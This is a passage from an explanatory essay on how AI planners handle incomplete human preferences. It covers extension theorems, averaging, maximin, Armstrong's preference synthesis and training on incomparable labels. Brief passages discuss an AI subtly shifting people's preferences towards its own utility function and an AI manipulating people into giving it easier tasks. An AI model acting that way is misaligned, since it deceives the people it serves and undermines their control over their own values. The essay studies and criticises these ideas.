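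Such limits depend on which other options the planner considers. If it also considered a world with scores of 20 and 0, worth 14 at w = 0.7, A's largest loss would rise from 3.1 to 8, although A itself would be unchanged. This is a good reason to use the status quo as the threshold, since adding another option cannot make A worse than S.

### Too few rankings or too many

A guarantee over a set of rankings does not protect anyone whose ranking is outside the set. If the planner used weights from 0.5 to 0.7, B would be worth at least 6.5, and even a maximin planner would choose it over A. But for someone with a weight of 0.3, B is worth 4.3, less than the status quo. The planner would still correctly report that the plan was acceptable under every ranking it had considered.

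A missing score is harder to notice than a missing weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work unless at least one of the functions it considers is close to the true reward. Liu and colleagues tested this by scoring policies on features absent from training. In the pandemic simulation, for example, the true reward included political costs that the proxy left out. Their planner lost some of its advantage when it considered only combinations of the known features, but hardly any when it considered the broader set.

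Broader sets can instead rule out too many changes. Suppose the evaluators add a third score for continuity with the past, on which A is a tenth of a point worse than S. A is still better unless continuity gets more than about 91% of the total weight. If the set includes even one function that gives continuity more than that, A is no longer a necessary improvement, and only S remains. Any reform of a whole society will be worse than the present in some respect, so a set that includes every conceivable priority will rule out every such reform.

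Liu and colleagues limit their planner's caution by restricting it to combinations of known features, but this restriction also weakened the planner when a feature was missing. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses an adjustable parameter to set how far the true reward may lie from the learned one. Neither method gives designers a way to determine how wide the set should be. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the correlation, and the values they chose ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

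Defenders of the approach can reply that the evaluators can choose the set by deciding which priorities are reasonable, instead of using a formula. The evaluators might then exclude a function that gives 91% of the weight to continuity. They can also keep a veto over plans that pass the test, which gives some protection against omissions from the set.

### A long way in small steps

A planner that never proposes a radical change may still bring one about gradually. If the range of weights stays the same and no step is worse at any weight, then by transitivity the final result is no worse than S at any weight, but it may be unfamiliar. For example, ten steps that each add 0.7 to self-direction and subtract 0.3 from freedom from suffering lead from S to a world with scores of 12 and 2, one point away from B. The evaluators prefer that world to S by their own standards, but they might have wanted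 to see a description of it before the first step.

Even that protection disappears if the planner tolerates small losses. Suppose it may take any step that loses no more than 0.1 at any weight. Seven equal steps then lead from S to B, each losing exactly 0.1 at w = 0.3. The planner can prevent this by comparing each new state with the original status quo as well as with the current one. It would then reject the second step, because the result would be 0.2 worse than S at that weight. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a regret bound for one set of options does not generally hold for another, so the planner also has to recalculate any limit on regret as the available options change.

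The evaluators' standards may also shift along the way, since people who have lived with more self-direction may come to value it more. If their range of weights narrowed to between 0.4 and 0.7, B would beat S at every weight, and they would accept a world they could not rank before. Holding them to the original range would stop them learning from experience, but adopting each new range would let the planner change their standards and then satisfy them. It would be safer to have the evaluators judge the likely destination at the start and, before relying on a new range, to ask people who have not lived through the changes.

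### What caution costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold if the gold is unfamiliar too. A planner that stops at A may likewise miss a large gain from C. At w = 0.3, C is worth 9.1, which is 3.1 points more than A. That difference is three times A's advantage over S.

Some methods are less strict. Regan and Boutilier mention a percentile criterion, which ignores the least favourable cases. If we treat all weights in the range as equally likely, B is better than S for 84% of them and C is better than S for 79%, so a planner that required 80% agreement would accept B and reject C. But the evaluators have not said that the weights are equally likely, and a slightly different assumption could reverse the result. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes reducing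 rewards that models and people are unsure about, instead of assuming the worst. A simple version takes each option's value at w = 0.5 and subtracts a fraction of the difference between its highest and lowest values. If the fraction is one tenth, B scores 6.06 and narrowly beats A, but if it is one fifth, B scores 5.62 and loses. Whether the planner enters a radical world therefore depends on the fraction somebody chooses.

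Defenders of the strict rule can point out that no other sure option has a smaller maximum loss, and that choosing B or C risks a loss of 4.8. They can also question whether anyone has really lost 3.1 points. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) assumes that people could, given enough time, specify their preferences in full. On that assumption there is a correct weight, and if it is 0.3, the loss is real. But if the evaluators have no ranking of A and C, no fact about their preferences makes A the worse choice. This reply is sound, but it leaves out that the evaluators agree on the scores, and that by choosing A over C they accept a world that scores seven points lower on freedom from suffering.

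The best defence is that A may be temporary. If B and C remain available, keeping A for ten years before moving to C would lose at most 3.1 points in each of those years, whereas an irreversible move to C could lose up to 4.8 points every year afterwards. The defence is weaker if the chance to create C would disappear during the wait, or if the people who suffer during it had no part in the decision to wait.

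## Attempts to build a complete ranking from a partial one

Keeping A for now only postpones the choice between B and C. A planner that has to choose could use a completion, which keeps every comparison the evaluators make and fills in the rest. Completions always exist, but there are usually many, and they rank different options first. Researchers have proposed choosing one by averaging, by caution, or by a detailed procedure for combining a person's preferences. Common methods of training AI systems also produce a completion as a side effect of fitting a single score.

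### What the extension theorems guarantee

Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order extends to a complete one. His proof, which *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (2017) reviews, starts with two incomparable options, x and y, and places x above y. To keep the order transitive, it also places x and everything above x over y and everything below y. This cannot contradict an existing comparison. If something above x already ranked below something under y, then x would already rank below y, and the two would be comparable. Repeating the step ranks every remaining pair. *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem* (Zeller and Stevens, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of a more general version that allows ties.

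A computer can carry out these steps for a finite list of options. For infinite sets, the theorem shows that a completion exists but not how to construct one. William Zame and Luc Lauwers proved that no completion can be constructed for certain rankings that treat all generations equally when comparing infinite streams of welfare.

The four options in the running example have 12 completions without ties, since half of the 24 possible orderings place A above S. Six of the 12 put A first, but none of these is compatible with both independence and the evaluators' weights. Any completion that satisfies independence and ranks A above both B and C must also rank A above M, the coin toss between B and C, but M is worth more than A at every weight. Each of the other six completions corresponds to part of the range of weights.

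| Weight w | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.36 | C, A, S, B |
| 0.36 to 0.45 | C, A, B, S |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | C, B, A, S |
| 0.50 to 0.54 | B, C, A, S |
| 0.54 to 0.62 | B, A, C, S |
| 0.62 to 0.70 | B, A, S, C |

Preferences over lotteries that satisfy independence always have a completion that also satisfies it. The proof resembles Szpilrajn's. The swaps of one lottery for another that the evaluators favour form a cone. We can add to it any swap d that they neither favour nor oppose, along with every sum of a positive multiple of d and a swap already in the cone. This cannot reverse a strict preference. If it did, some favoured swap c plus a positive multiple of d would equal the reverse of a strictly favoured swap e. The reverse of that multiple of d would then equal c + e, which the evaluators favour, so they would already have opposed d.

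These theorems guarantee that the planner can fill the gaps in the evaluators' rankings without contradicting those rankings, but they give no reason to prefer one row of the table to another.

### Averaging the utilities

Averaging the utility functions seems even-handed, but it can lead the planner to choose a radical world. In the running example, the average of the functions at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 is the function at w = 0.5, which ranks the radical worlds B and C joint first and so doesn't determine which of them the planner would choose.

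This result depends on the scale of each function. Multiplying the function at w = 0.3 by 10 changes none of the evaluators' preferences, but the average then corresponds to a weight of

(10 × 0.3 + 0.7) / 11 ≈ 0.34,

and C comes first with about 8.6 points, while B falls below the status quo. Multiplying the function at w = 0.7 instead gives a weight of about 0.66 and puts B first. Even a 1% change in one function's scale is enough to break the tie.

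Rescaling each function to run from 0 to 1 across the menu doesn't solve the problem, because the planner draws up the menu and could decide whether B or C wins by choosing which terrible option to add. With the original four options, both functions span 4.8 points and B still ties with C. Suppose the planner adds a world with scores of 0 and 5, which is worse than S at every weight. The function at w = 0.3 now spans 5.6 points and the one at w = 0.7 spans 7.2, so rescaling shrinks the second more. The average of the rescaled functions then corresponds to a weight of about 0.475, and C wins. Adding a world with scores of 5 and 0 instead moves the weight to about 0.54, and B wins.

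The evaluators' agreed scores supply a common scale, but the range still has several midpoints, depending on how it is expressed. Suppose they state the same range as a rate of exchange, with one point of self-direction worth between 3/7 and 7/3 points of freedom from suffering. The midpoint of these rates is about 1.38, which corresponds to a weight of 0.58 on self-direction and favours B. If they instead state the rate as points of self-direction per point of freedom from suffering, the midpoint corresponds to a weight of 0.42 and favours C.

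### Filling gaps with caution

Gilboa and colleagues instead derive a completion from a principle about certainty. They describe a person by two rankings. One is incomplete and contains the preferences the person can justify to others. The other is complete and describes what the person will choose, since people have to make decisions even when they can't justify a preference.

Consistency requires the complete ranking to keep every comparison in the incomplete one. Default to Certainty requires the person to choose a sure result over an uncertain act unless the act is at least as good in the incomplete ranking. If the incomplete ranking has Bewley's form, and the complete one is transitive and continuous, these two conditions imply maximin, which ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set of probabilities.

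We can see why from the reform that gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 6 if it fails, with a chance of success between 0.3 and 0.6. Its lowest expected value is −1.2. The reform is not definitely at least as good as a sure loss of 1, so the person accepts the loss. The reform is better than a sure loss of 1.3 at every probability in that range, so Consistency requires the person to choose the reform. The break-even point is therefore a sure loss of 1.2.

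The completed ranking can violate independence, and Gilboa and colleagues defend this. Suppose one bet pays 1 in the first of two states and another pays 1 in the second. A person who knows nothing about which state is likelier might treat the bets as equal. Independence then requires the person to treat an even mixture of the two bets as equal to a mixture of the first bet with itself, which is just the first bet. But the even mixture pays a half in both states, so it seems reasonable to prefer it to the first bet, whose payoff is uncertain.

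Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is extreme. Without the default to certainty, the complete ranking might use only some of the probabilities in the set. If it also satisfied full independence, it would use just one, and they note that people may find choosing a single probability too arbitrary. Girlanda (2014), in *From Preferences to Choice*, generalises the model to a person who considers several ways of completing the same ranking. This raises the question of how to weigh them.

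The theorem assumes that people can rank all sure outcomes, so it does not apply directly to the gap in the evaluators' ranking between B and S. Balanced worlds, whose two scores are equal, could again serve as the sure outcomes. If the evaluators chose a balanced world over any option that was not definitely at least as good, each option would count at its lowest value, and the ranking would be A, S, B, C. This ranking is missing from the table of weights because it violates independence. It also assumes a preference for balance that the evaluators might not have.

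### Armstrong's procedure

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a more ambitious method in a 2019 research agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system infers what a person wants. The designers supply the assumptions and the method of synthesis, and the system makes most of the inferences.

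Armstrong starts from people's mental models rather than their behaviour, because behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences. The same actions could come from a person who pursues a goal competently or from one who tries to avoid it and always fails. The method works roughly as follows.

1. The system identifies partial preferences. Each compares two situations in a person's mental model that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor.
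2. It works out what the parts of the mental model refer to in the real world.
3. It sorts the preferences by type. Some concern the world, some concern the kind of person one wants to be, and some are meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences.
4. It groups similar preferences and generalises each group until it can compare any two possible worlds.
5. It adds the results together, with weights. Meta-preferences can adjust these weights, while a person's views about the whole project guide its design.

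Armstrong's method produces a utility function for one person at about one time. It begins with a default way of combining preferences and limits how far meta-preferences can change it, because they could otherwise reinforce themselves. For example, the wish for a simple moral system is itself simple, so a system that gave extra weight to simple preferences would strengthen that wish. Armstrong aims for an adequate result rather than an elegant one, since pursuing elegance might sacrifice real preferences.

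In the running example, the evaluators probably have partial preferences for more self-direction and for less suffering, other things being equal. These imply that A is better than S, but they don't determine how to trade one value against the other, so the trade-off has to come from the weights. If a meta-preference such as "comfort should not count for more than freedom" raised w from 0.49 to 0.51, the planner would switch from C to B.

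Armstrong argues that even a rough version could avoid terrible outcomes. Suppose an AI system considered ending all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Most people have partial preferences that are clearly against total loneliness, so a capable system should recognise the mistake. This argument works well for plans that people would reject on sight, but it doesn't help with choosing between B and C, because there is no clear verdict for the system to recognise.

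*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* is sympathetic to the goal but objects that the plan relies on too many parts designed by hand. In image recognition, researchers spent years designing features by hand, but larger models with more computing power then did better. The paper also questions the reliance on meta-preferences, because people often endorse principles of reasoning that would be disastrous if a machine applied them.

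Another critic questioned the fourth step. Someone may value happy conscious experience but be unable to tell whether an arbitrary physical system has any, so it is unclear how machine learning could extend that preference to all possible worlds. Armstrong replied that this problem belongs to the second step, and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve it. He also wondered whether partial preferences need to become complete before a system combines them.

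Armstrong made the more troubling suggestion that an AI system might subtly shift people's preferences towards the finished utility function if that function seemed safe, reasoning that people tend to reject any account of their true preferences that a machine gives them. A commenter replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less. If evaluators had no ranking of B and C, the system would also be creating the preference that justified its choice, as an opening question does when it anchors later answers.

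Armstrong's later work addresses an earlier stage, when the concepts themselves break down. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he gives the example of energy, a concept that physicists had to extend when they gave up the ether and adopted relativity. The new concept differed from the old one but clearly continued it. People may need to extend "self-direction" in the same way before they can score a world like B. They would then have a score but would still need a weight.

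### Several people with gaps

A planner that serves a group has to combine the members' preferences as well as complete them. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers weighting each person's completed utility function by how intense their preferences are and then adding the functions. One difficulty is that many people have preferences about other people's lives, such as which religion others follow, and the sum would count these too.

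The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for adding utilities. He showed that if every individual and society as a whole satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon studied the case where individuals' preferences are incomplete. In 2013 they found that a general rule for combining such preferences could not be utilitarian under their conditions. In 2015 they showed that a utilitarian sum is possible for a single fixed set of preferences, but that incomplete preferences narrow down the weights even less than complete preferences do.

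Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, proves a broader impossibility result. No rule for combining sets of utility functions can meet all of these conditions:

- it ranks every pair of options
- it satisfies independence
- it treats two options as equal if every function does
- its ranking of two options depends only on the values that the functions assign to those two
- it does not rank everything as equal.

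The running example shows how the proof works. Under these conditions, only the range of possible gains from a swap matters. Moving from C to B changes the value by anything from −4.8 to 4.8, and so does moving from B to C. Because the ranges are the same, the rule cannot favour either option, and a complete ranking must treat B and C as equal. Independence then extends this equality to any swap with a narrower range, because a mixture of swaps whose worst cases occur at different weights can have a narrower range than any of them. The gain from S to A is always 1, which lies between −4.8 and 4.8, so A and S must also be equal. By the same argument, so must everything else.

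One option is to give up completeness and accept only the comparisons that hold under every weighted sum in a set. Suppose one group of evaluators accepts weights from 0.3 to 0.5 on self-direction, another accepts 0.5 to 0.7, and the two groups count equally. The sums then correspond to weights from 0.4 to 0.6. Across that range, both B and C are better than S, although the first group cannot rank B against S and the second cannot rank C against S. The combined ranking still has gaps between A, B and C. If the set also includes sums that give all the weight to either group, the range returns to 0.3 to 0.7, and B and C are again incomparable with S.

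Danan also describes rules that keep completeness and weaken independence. One takes each person's lowest utility for an option and then the least favourable weighted sum of those utilities. Another takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest values, with weight α on the lowest. For a single evaluator in the running example, the second rule picks C if α is below 0.5, B between 0.5 and about 0.61, and A above that. α is meant to express an attitude to inequality, but in this example it determines which society people will live in.

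A two-stage rule avoids giving up either coherence or completeness altogether. The planner first consults the incomplete but coherent ranking and uses the complete one only when the first does not rank the options. This also keeps a record of which comparisons came from the evaluators and which from the rule.

### How training fills gaps

The usual way to train an AI system on human preferences keeps no such record. Annotators see two answers and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952, then gives each answer a score u and sets the probability that people prefer the first to

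1 / (1 + exp(−(u₁ − u₂))).

Training finds the scores that best fit the annotators' choices. The fitted model gives every answer a score, so it ranks all of them. Benavoli and colleagues proved that when annotators have to choose between answers they have no ranking for, their choices can look like those of someone who has one utility function but makes mistakes.

Drago and colleagues note that designers sometimes let people decline to compare two options and then discard those cases. But a model trained on the remaining comparisons can still rank those options. Suppose a designer asks evaluators to compare all the options in the running example and keeps only their preference for A over S. A model that values worlds by a weighted sum of the two scores then has one data point, in which A scores one higher than S on both. If training starts the weights at zero and adjusts them in the direction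 that improves the fit, it raises both weights equally. This gives w = 0.5, so the model ranks B and C above A even though the evaluators supplied no comparison involving either.

The result also depends on the units of measurement. If the designer records freedom from suffering in units a tenth as large, moving from S to A raises that score by 10. Training then raises that score's weight ten times as fast, and each old unit also contains ten new ones. In the original units, the weight on self-direction therefore falls to 1/101, about 0.01, far outside the range the evaluators accept. The model would choose C while still fitting its only training example.

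### A label for incomparable options

The method of Drago and colleagues, which they published in July 2026, keeps the answers that others discard. An expert can prefer either option, call them equal or call them incomparable. The model gives each option d separate utilities, and δ lists the first option's advantage over the second on each one. Each of the four answers has a score:

- first preferred: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
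- second preferred: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ·√d·std(δ) + β.

Here std(δ) is the standard deviation of the advantages, which is large when the utilities disagree. The parameters α and β measure how readily the expert calls options equal or incomparable, and γ measures how sensitive the expert is to conflict. The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. With one utility and without the last two answers, this becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

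The table shows the formula's results for the functions at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, with α = 0.1, β = 0 and γ = 1.

| Comparison | δ | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or S | (1, 1) | 52% | 7% | 21% | 19% |
| B or S | (−0.7, 3.7) | 16% | 1% | 4% | 79% |
| B or C | (−4.8, 4.8) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

Drago and colleagues prove that the learning problem cannot be convex. They require that the most likely answer be "equal" when two options have the same utilities, and "incomparable" when each is far better on some utility. An expert who calls two options incomparable has not said which one is better on which utility. The answer therefore fits equally well whether the first option is much better on utility 1 and much worse on utility 2, or the reverse. It fits badly in between, where the options are nearly equal. The error is then low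 at both ends and high in the middle, which is impossible for a convex function.

For two utilities and a fixed number of features, they find the best fit efficiently by splitting the problem into a manageable number of convex problems. It is an open question whether a similar method works for three or more utilities. If not, the extra error from stopping at a local optimum grows with the share of "incomparable" answers, so it could be greatest for the unfamiliar options where the label is most useful.

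Even unlimited data would not fully determine the utilities. With two utility functions, the data determine their sum, but they determine the disagreement between them only up to a scale factor that depends on γ. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities fit equally well. The designer therefore has to fix γ, and this choice can make the fitted utilities agree on a ranking of two options that evaluators often call incomparable. For example, the functions at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6, with γ = 2, produce exactly the same probabilities as those in the table, but B beats S at both weights. A planner that used the learned functions to test for unanimous improvements would propose B, although the same model predicts that the evaluators will call B and S incomparable 79% of the time. A safer test would use the predicted answers as well as the fitted utilities.

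The sum of the utilities is only an average, and it again gives B and C the same value. A designer may still be tempted to treat it as the expert's real ranking, because the data determine it and any policy that maximises it under the learned utilities also maximises it under the true ones.

### Language models as evaluators

Designers can also fill gaps by asking a language model to judge outcomes instead of people. A model will rank B against C if its instructions require an answer, so the quality of its ranking matters.

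In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues measured how coherent such rankings are. They had language models choose between two outcomes at a time, presented each pair in both orders, and fitted a utility function to the choices. Larger models were more decisive, and their choices fitted a utility function more closely. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the preferences tested formed cycles.

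These results show that capable models produce orderly rankings when they have to choose. They are weaker evidence of complete preferences, because the models had to pick one outcome each time. A model that always picks the outcome listed first looks indifferent when its choices are averaged over both orders, but it might instead have no ranking of the two outcomes. The small-improvement test could help to tell these cases apart. Another reason for caution is that leading models' stated preferences varied considerably with the format of the questions, as Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation*.

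Suppose a model did have a stable and complete ranking, and put B above C under every wording. The planner would then know how the model ranks B and C, but the evaluators would still have no ranking of their own. The model might help them more by describing considerations they had missed, so that they could try the comparison again.

### Objections to a single utility function

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a single complete ranking. He starts from results in population ethics, many of them by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Each shows that several plausible principles about which populations are better, taken together, rank some populations in a circle. Any complete and transitive ranking must therefore violate at least one of the principles. Learning the ranking from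 human feedback doesn't avoid this, since a network that outputs a single score still produces a complete ranking.

Eckersley thinks averaging works no better. A designer might set an exchange rate between total and average well-being that seems sensible for the present population. If new technology then allowed a far larger population, the total could grow so much that the average no longer affected the result. Similarly, evaluators may find a value of the weight w in the running example reasonable for small reforms like A but have no reason to trust it for worlds as different as B and C.

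Eckersley's alternative is to allow uncertainty, and two theorems establish the minimum amount required. If the system leaves comparisons in the circle undefined, it must leave at least two undefined, because transitivity would fill a single gap. If it instead assigns probabilities to different complete rankings, at least one of the n + 1 principles in a circle must have a probability of at least 1/(n + 1) of being violated, because every complete ranking violates at least one principle and the probabilities of violation therefore add up to at least 1. With four principles, at least one must have a 25% or greater chance of being violated.

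Eckersley admits it is hard to know how a system with gaps in its ranking should act. It could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, search for a clearly better action or study the question further, but none of these is ideal. Probabilities over rankings are easier to act on. For example, a system could take the action most likely to be best if its lead over the next was large enough, and otherwise ask for supervision. But for evaluators who have no ranking, those probabilities would not describe anything they believe.

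Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that an AI system with a complete ranking might reliably promote some outcomes over others before people have formed any preference between them. It might, for instance, steer people towards particular careers or forms of society. They also point out that rationality does not require a complete ranking. Many decision theorists ask only that preferences have some coherent completion, and the extension theorems show that preferences can meet this standard while remaining incomplete.

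Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest preferences that are complete within a context but not across contexts. An AI tool would rank the ways of doing its current task but have no preference about which task it was given. This would remove its incentive to manipulate people into giving it easier tasks, though they say that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences at scale. A planner could likewise use a complete ranking to choose the schedule and budget for A, while leaving A, B and C unranked. Wentworth and Lorell argue that capable agents will fill the gaps in their own preferences, so designers have a reason to check that the preferences stay incomplete across contexts.

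The fact that a planner must act does not show that it needs a complete ranking. One objection is that a planner that keeps S when it could have built B has put S ahead of B in practice, so refusing to choose a completion only hides the choice. This is right about responsibility, because the people living under S bear the results of inaction whether or not anyone calls it a preference. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that almost any behaviour, including doing nothing, can be described as maximising some utility function. Such a description need not predict what the system would do with a different set of options.

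Choosing once also commits the planner to much less than adopting a completion does. Tossing a coin to pick B over C settles only that choice, whereas adopting w = 0.51 also settles how the planner will trade self-direction against suffering in every later plan, and means it will treat an evaluator who disagrees as mistaken. When the planner has to choose between options that the evaluators' preferences don't rank, it should therefore tell them that it used a rule to choose, and leave those options unranked in its record of their preferences.
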